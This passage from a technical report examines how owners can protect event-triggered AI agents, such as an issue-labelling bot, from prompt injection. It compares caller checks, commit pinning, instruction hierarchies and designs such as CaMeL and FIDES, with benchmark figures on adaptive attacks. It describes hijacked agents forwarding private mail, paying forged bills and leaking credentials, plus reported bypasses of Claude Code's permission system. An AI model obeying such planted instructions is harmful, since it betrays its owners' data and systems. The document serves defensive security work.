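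A time cutoff works for the whole discussion, provided the time comes from the event that passed the check. Jha recommends carrying one event identifier from authorisation to the end of the run. If the code has to search the history, it should accept only events from the same caller, ignore any that happened after the job arrived, and stop if more than one fits. Requiring the same caller would have blocked the triage collaborator, but more than one event can still match. A maintainer who removes and reapplies her own label while the first run is starting creates two matching events, and a comment posted between them could enter the earlier run.

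Locking the issue prevents changes rather than filtering them out. In GitHub's agentic workflows, the lock starts in the workflow's first job and lasts until the run ends. Khan's swap could still happen between the triggering event and the start of that job. GitHub presents the feature mainly as a way to stop several runs from changing one issue at once, and the gap matters less for that use.

Pull requests can't be locked this way, but a workflow can fetch a specific version of the code. Git, the system that stores a project's versions, gives every commit an identifier calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new identifier. If the workflow fetches the approved commit by its identifier, the agent gets the code the reviewer approved, but if it fetches the branch by name, the agent gets whatever the contributor pushed last. A pull request's description and comments are not part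 of a commit, so they still need a cutoff.

All these methods also discard honest corrections. If a user adds a missing error message a minute after the maintainer calls the agent, the agent will ignore it, and somebody will have to call the agent again. This small inconvenience is justified when the agent can push code. If the agent only attaches labels, an owner might reasonably accept the risk of a late edit.

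### The cost to agents that serve the public

When a code-writing agent works for a project's own developers, people with write access lose nothing if strict checks stop strangers from starting it. The defaults of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub suit this case well.

These checks work badly for an agent that sorts public issues. If nine in ten reports come from outside the project, a write-access check limits the agent to the remaining tenth, which comes from project members who could have chosen the labels themselves. GitHub Next's example of its integrity filter has the same problem. Its daily job labels new issues from trusted contributors and leaves strangers' issues for a person to sort.

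Some workflows need the opposite of the usual check. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, describes a setting for moderation and sorting that skips comments from owners, members and collaborators. The agent runs only on comments from everyone else, because those are the ones it is meant to moderate.

Running the agent on a timer partly solves the problem. Scheduled runs skip the write-access check in Anthropic's action, so an agent can go through the day's issues every morning without letting strangers start it. Anthropic's guide includes a daily report like this, which covers the previous day's commits and the open issues. Strangers can't choose when the agent runs or run up the bill by opening 200 issues, because it still runs only once a day, though that run may take longer. They still write much of what the agent reads, but the agent in the guide has only two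 tools, one for listing commits and one for listing issues, so it can't do much harm if their text misleads it.

The other option is to have a maintainer start each run by labeling the issue or mentioning the agent. This works if she would have read the issue anyway. If she mentions the agent on every new issue to get through the backlog, her approval provides about as much information as starting the runs on a timer would.

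RyotaK recommends against letting people without write access start an agent at all, even where its permissions seem harmless. He argues that the barriers inside Claude Code are not strong enough for hostile text, and he has reported around 50 ways to get past its permission system and run commands. This is a good reason not to let strangers start any agent that could reach a command line, whatever its settings are supposed to allow. It applies much less to the version of the labelling agent in which the model has no tools, never has access to a key, and returns one word for ordinary code to check. A project can let strangers start that version if it is willing to accept some wrong labels and pay for the runs.

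## Tests of defences that track where text came from

The labelling agent usually reads a stranger's issue, no matter who starts the run. From then on, the owner relies on safeguards within the run. Developers have trained models to give outside text less weight, written code that tracks where each piece of text came from, and restricted agents so that a hijacked run can do little damage.

Many tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts an agent in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The attacker's instructions sit in data that the agent reads while it works. Researchers record how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

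### Teaching the model to rank its sources

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that a model learns in training, so that it follows the more trusted one when two conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists four kinds of source: safety policies in system messages, guidance from developers, requests from users, and information found online.

Other methods change only the prompt, not the model. Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt are outside text. Anthropic also marks text from a webhook, by wrapping it in an "untrusted" block. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task.

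David C expected such measures only to reduce the chance of a successful attack. For some models, that chance had fallen substantially by mid-2026.

### Injection results for 2026 models

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a test of indirect injection. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

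The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent. Attacks succeeded in 3.7% of cases without added safeguards. With Auto Mode, which scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions, they succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The headline is too hopeful, because even if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The result also depends on both the model and the added software, so another product built on Opus 5 may do worse.

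A model's resistance to attack depends heavily on the kind of work it is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For the newer Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt success rate of 7.03% in a coding environment against an attacker that adapts. Figures from these different tests don't form a trend, because the newer model's higher rate in coding may be due to stronger attacks.

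### How many attempts an outsider gets

Claude Opus 4.5 gave way to 4.7% of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ

This gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, especially at 100, so attacks probably almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed early in others. An owner who knows only the average rate can't tell which of these applies to their agent.

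The researchers chose the number of attempts in these tests, but for a deployed agent that number depends largely on the trigger. A caller check therefore lowers the risk of injection by limiting how many attempts a stranger gets, even though it leaves the run's trust at 0.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks because its developers knew what those attacks looked like. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adjusted to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and tried an improved version. It also ran a contest with more than 500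 human participants.

Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

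Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and chose the method most likely to work against each defence. Their results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but give little evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would. The defences also protected models older than Opus 5.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker attacker, which was told only which of its attempts had worked, not which defence it faced. Another language model then rewrote the planted text for six rounds. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 28.0% against the PIGuard filter and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter.

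This attacker resembles a stranger who can trigger the agent directly, like the researchers who wrote to Zenity's customer-service agent and improved their messages after reading each reply. When the trigger is indirect, the attacker has to wait for somebody else to start a run in each round.

Model developers now use adaptive attackers in training. OpenAI's GPT-Red learns to find injections while other models learn to resist them. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it was trained against GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's results were worse when attacks came through tools and outside content. A stranger's issue or email reaches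 an agent as outside content.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, a model turns the user's request into a program before it receives any outside text. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and records where every value came from. The design doesn't need the model to detect an attack.

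Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to her manager on Slack.

1. The planning model reads her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program with three steps: fetch three emails, summarise them, and send the summary to the manager.
2. The interpreter fetches the emails and labels them with their origin. The planning model never sees them.
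3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The summary keeps the emails' labels.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the owner's policy. The recipient came from the user's request, so the stranger did not choose it. The policy also has to allow the manager to see text taken from these emails.

An email that tells the assistant to forward private mail to an outside address may mislead the second model, but the model has no way to send anything. The program contains no forwarding step and the emails cannot add one, though the sender can still corrupt the summary.

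The protection is weaker when the request leaves an important detail to the outside text. For example, one AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. CaMeL's labels show that the amount and payee came from the file, so the policy can block the payment or require the user to confirm it. If the policy allows any payee, the agent will pay a forged bill while following its plan exactly.

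Setting the plan early also makes the program harder to write. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for output it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers must add a full description of each tool's output before the design becomes reasonably useful. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

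### FIDES: labels that block an action

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step during the run, as an ordinary agent does. Every value is labelled trusted or untrusted, and the conversation becomes untrusted once it contains any untrusted value, as in Biba's low-water mark policy. Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two rules.

- An action with real consequences may go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted conversation.
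- If R is the set of people who would receive some data, and S is the set of people allowed to read it, the agent may send the data only when R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is an allowed reader.

The second rule covers cases like GitLost, which integrity labels alone would miss. For a file from a private repository, S contains only people with access to it. R for a public comment is everybody, so the rule blocks the comment even if the owner lets untrusted runs post comments.

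With these rules alone, one email from a stranger would stop the agent from doing almost anything else. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a variable name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the text. If the plan depends on something in the text, the planning model can query an isolated model that returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer gives the stranger at most one bit of influence over the plan, which an owner may decide to accept.

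This would suit the labelling agent well, since a choice among four labels carries only two bits of information. But Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo evaluation because few of its tasks need them.

### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran each configuration with GPT-4o against AgentDojo's most effective attack on that model. The completion figures below were measured without attacks and are unweighted averages across the four settings.

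| Agent | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same label checks. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection. Some of that loss comes from the model rather than the design, because a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables much better and raised completion on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

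The zeros exclude three attacks on FIDES with label checks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful. The researchers rejected them after reading the runs, because in cases of this kind a check had blocked the action, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only some text. Excluding attacks that change only text makes sense for an assistant whose user will read the answer, but less sense for an agent that posts its text in public.

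They also labelled as untrusted every field that at least one of AgentDojo's attacks uses, so the labels were guaranteed to be right for this benchmark. An owner has to label fields without knowing which ones the next attack will use, and a wrong label can let an attack through however well the code enforces it.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and nine other defences. They judged CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most. Rewording an attack does not help against a design that tracks where data came from, if the design's policy is correct.

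### Newer designs

Several successors try to keep the protection while leaving the agent more useful. ROPE, from 2026, accepts a sensitive input, such as a payee, only if its value traces back to the user. In the AutoDojo tests, it lowered task completion by at most seven points. Ma and several colleagues designed both ROPE and AutoDojo, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

Progent, the limit on tool calls that Wu and colleagues tried on email agents, also lowers performance by at most seven points. The adaptive attacker succeeded against it 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT has a similar aim but uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the task. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against it, but to no more than 9.0%. DRIFT lowered performance by 25 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

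*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents, where one agent's output can become another's input, by also restricting what the agents may send one another. Someone still has to write the policy for each connection.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar finds no mainstream harness that has adopted CaMeL, and names Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI among those that have not.

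### Runs without a trusted request

CaMeL and FIDES protect a user's request from the text the agent reads afterwards. Costa and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, assume the user's message is trustworthy. But a run that begins with a stranger's email may have no such message.

A careless implementation could then make things worse. Copilot Studio can put event details and the author's instructions in one payload. If a harness passed that payload to CaMeL as the user's request, a stranger's text in the event details could influence the plan, and the interpreter would carry it out. FIDES also labels the first messages as trusted by default, although a developer can change the label.

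The owner has to supply the missing request in advance. A scheduled task in Claude Code already has one, the saved prompt, and a planning model could write its program from that prompt before the run reads anything. For the labelling agent, the maintainers could write the program themselves:

1. Take the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event.
2. Fetch the issue and mark its text as untrusted.
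3. Have an isolated model choose one of the four labels.
4. Attach that label to the issue with the number from step 1.

The stranger chooses when this program runs and has two bits of influence over the result. The issue's contents cannot redirect the label to a different issue, as they could in Google's flawed example workflow. But the stranger can still use those two bits to start any workflow that a label triggers.

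A support inbox needs more than one plan because customers ask for different things. Costa and colleagues suggest letting an isolated model choose from a fixed list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. Whoever writes to the inbox then selects the plan, so the list must contain only plans that the owner would let any stranger start at any time.

Many owners write a broad instruction instead, such as "deal with whatever arrives". Ma and colleagues found that attacks work best on such requests. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user lets outside text decide, then used the benchmark's fixed attack on an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

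| What the user specifies | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The action and all its details | 43.3% |
| The action, but not every detail | 63.9% |
| Neither; the outside text decides | 87.5% |

In the last group of tasks, an attack can appear as one more item on the list of work, so it doesn't have to look like an instruction. Three filters that had seemed strong against the fixed attack failed to stop 46% to 54% of adaptive attacks on these tasks.

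Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept every group at or below 11%. But on many of the tasks in the last group, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so the agent was safe partly because it could not do the task. FIDES also failed many banking tasks, because they required the agent to read a file and follow what it said. When writing the plan, the owner has to decide whether a stranger should be allowed to set the task, since this can't be determined from any label.

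### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An owner can also assume that a stranger will hijack the run, and limit what the hijacked run can do. The best-known guide for this is Willison's (2025) *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, which advises users never to combine private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is not good enough in web security. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route that carried data out, but users who connect tools from several makers have no single vendor to do this for them.

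Willison's rule is about stolen data, while Meta's Agents Rule of Two also covers harmful changes. As McKerchar states it, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, can access sensitive systems, and can change things outside itself.

The labelling agent has to read strangers' issues to be useful, so it can keep only one of the other two properties.

| Version of the labelling agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outside changes | What it must give up |
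|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a public issue and attaches a label, with no secrets in reach | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Also has a shell on a machine that holds credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | The credentials, or the shell |
| Has a shell on an empty machine without network access | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing more |
| Searches a private repository for related bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | The private repository, or the power to attach labels itself |
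| Reads only maintainers' text | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing, but it no longer sorts strangers' reports |

The third version can still try to reproduce bugs that don't depend on an outside service. If the maintainers want to keep the private search, the agent can suggest a label and a maintainer can attach it. The last version satisfies the rule only if the agent's memory also contains no strangers' text from earlier runs.

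Starting the agent with a maintainer's comment doesn't change any row, because the rule concerns what the agent reads and not who called it.

Connected workflows need to be assessed together. Cline's issue-sorting job could not publish anything, and its release job read no issues. But the two jobs shared a cache, so together they had all three properties.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply but crude, because it doesn't measure how much an agent could disclose or change. Under a strict reading, it forbids the agent from searching a private repository and then attaching one of four labels, which could disclose only two bits per issue. It also permits an agent with no sensitive access to relabel or close every issue in the project, so an owner still needs to limit the agent's changes.

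### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its task requires. McKerchar describes several ways of doing this for agents.

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses the agent's process can reach. Many harnesses leave it off by default. It does not stop the agent from misusing a tool or key it is supposed to have.

Credential isolation keeps a key out of the model's prompt by having a separate process add it when the agent makes a request. But if the agent can write the web address for the request, a hijacked agent may send the key to an attacker's server. A sealed tool prevents this by fixing the address and form of the request in code, so the agent can only choose the tool and fill in permitted values. The labelling agent needs only one sealed tool, which attaches a label from the list to the issue that started the run.

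Partial restrictions can look complete. Fendley and colleagues describe a workflow built on Google's official Gemini action that marked a stranger's text as untrusted, warned the model about it, and allowed only a short list of commands. An attacker could still hijack the agent because those commands could reach credentials. Google has since fixed the problem.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission when a task needs it and withdrawing it afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks. If an agent starts on every new email, someone would have to grant it the same permission all day. A small set of permanent permissions is probably more practical for such agents.

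### Lost usefulness

The main objection to these limits is that people want agents because they can read private data, take in outside material and act on it. McKerchar accepts this and writes that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful.

How much an owner loses by using such a defence depends on the job. The owner loses almost nothing on labelling, because the useful outputs fit on a short list. The loss is much larger for an assistant that answers customers from their own records, but the owner can sometimes divide the work. One agent reads the email and fills in a form, and ordinary code looks up only the records of the customer whose account sent the email. The customer then cannot obtain anyone else's data, even if the agent follows a hostile instruction. Open-ended work, such as fixing a bug, cannot be divided as well, so the owner has to accept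 the delay of having a person review the result.

Harm through permitted actions is harder to prevent. A hijacked agent can misuse a service it already has access to without stealing a key. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds could send them to the wrong people. The owner can cap the amount, tie each refund to its order and prefer actions that somebody can reverse. These limits set a maximum loss per run. If strangers can start runs, the owner also needs a limit on the total loss across runs.

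### Human confirmation

A person can approve the actions that code can't safely decide. McKerchar recommends requiring approval only for rare and irreversible actions, such as deploying code, and letting frequent, harmless ones through. Each approval should apply to one specific request, so that the agent can't reuse it.

People tire of approval requests, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmations users click through may create only the illusion of oversight. Reserving them for rare actions is a good solution when the user starts the runs. It works less well when outsiders can start them, because a stranger who opens 200 issues may trigger 200 approval requests and hide the harmful one among them. The owner can reduce this risk by limiting how many requests each account can trigger.

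An event can also arrive when nobody is available to approve the agent's action. If the agent waits for approval, it can't give the immediate response that was probably the reason for starting it automatically.

### What benchmarks leave out about event-started agents

AgentDojo's tasks all begin with a request from an honest user. The benchmark doesn't test runs started by a stranger's event, or plans that an owner wrote months earlier for such events. Judging by their design, CaMeL and FIDES should work with these plans, since a plan would be as trusted as a user's request, but the AgentDojo figures don't test this. Task completion could be higher than on AgentDojo, because people can test a fixed plan in advance, or lower, because strangers send things the owner didn't foresee.

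The benchmark also measures whether an attacker reaches a particular goal. A stranger who starts a run at a bad moment, or uses up the day's quota by opening blank issues, would not count as successful.

Test attacks may differ from what strangers send. McKerchar cites an April 2026 study by Google of injections on public web pages. The injections ranged from pranks and attempts to influence search results to attempts at data theft, and the malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent that meets mostly pranks will do better than its score against expert attackers suggests, until an expert targets it.

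AgentDojo also tests one task at a time, so its results don't show whether FIDES's labels would remain in an agent's saved memory. To find out, researchers would have to keep the memory between runs and check whether the labels are still there.
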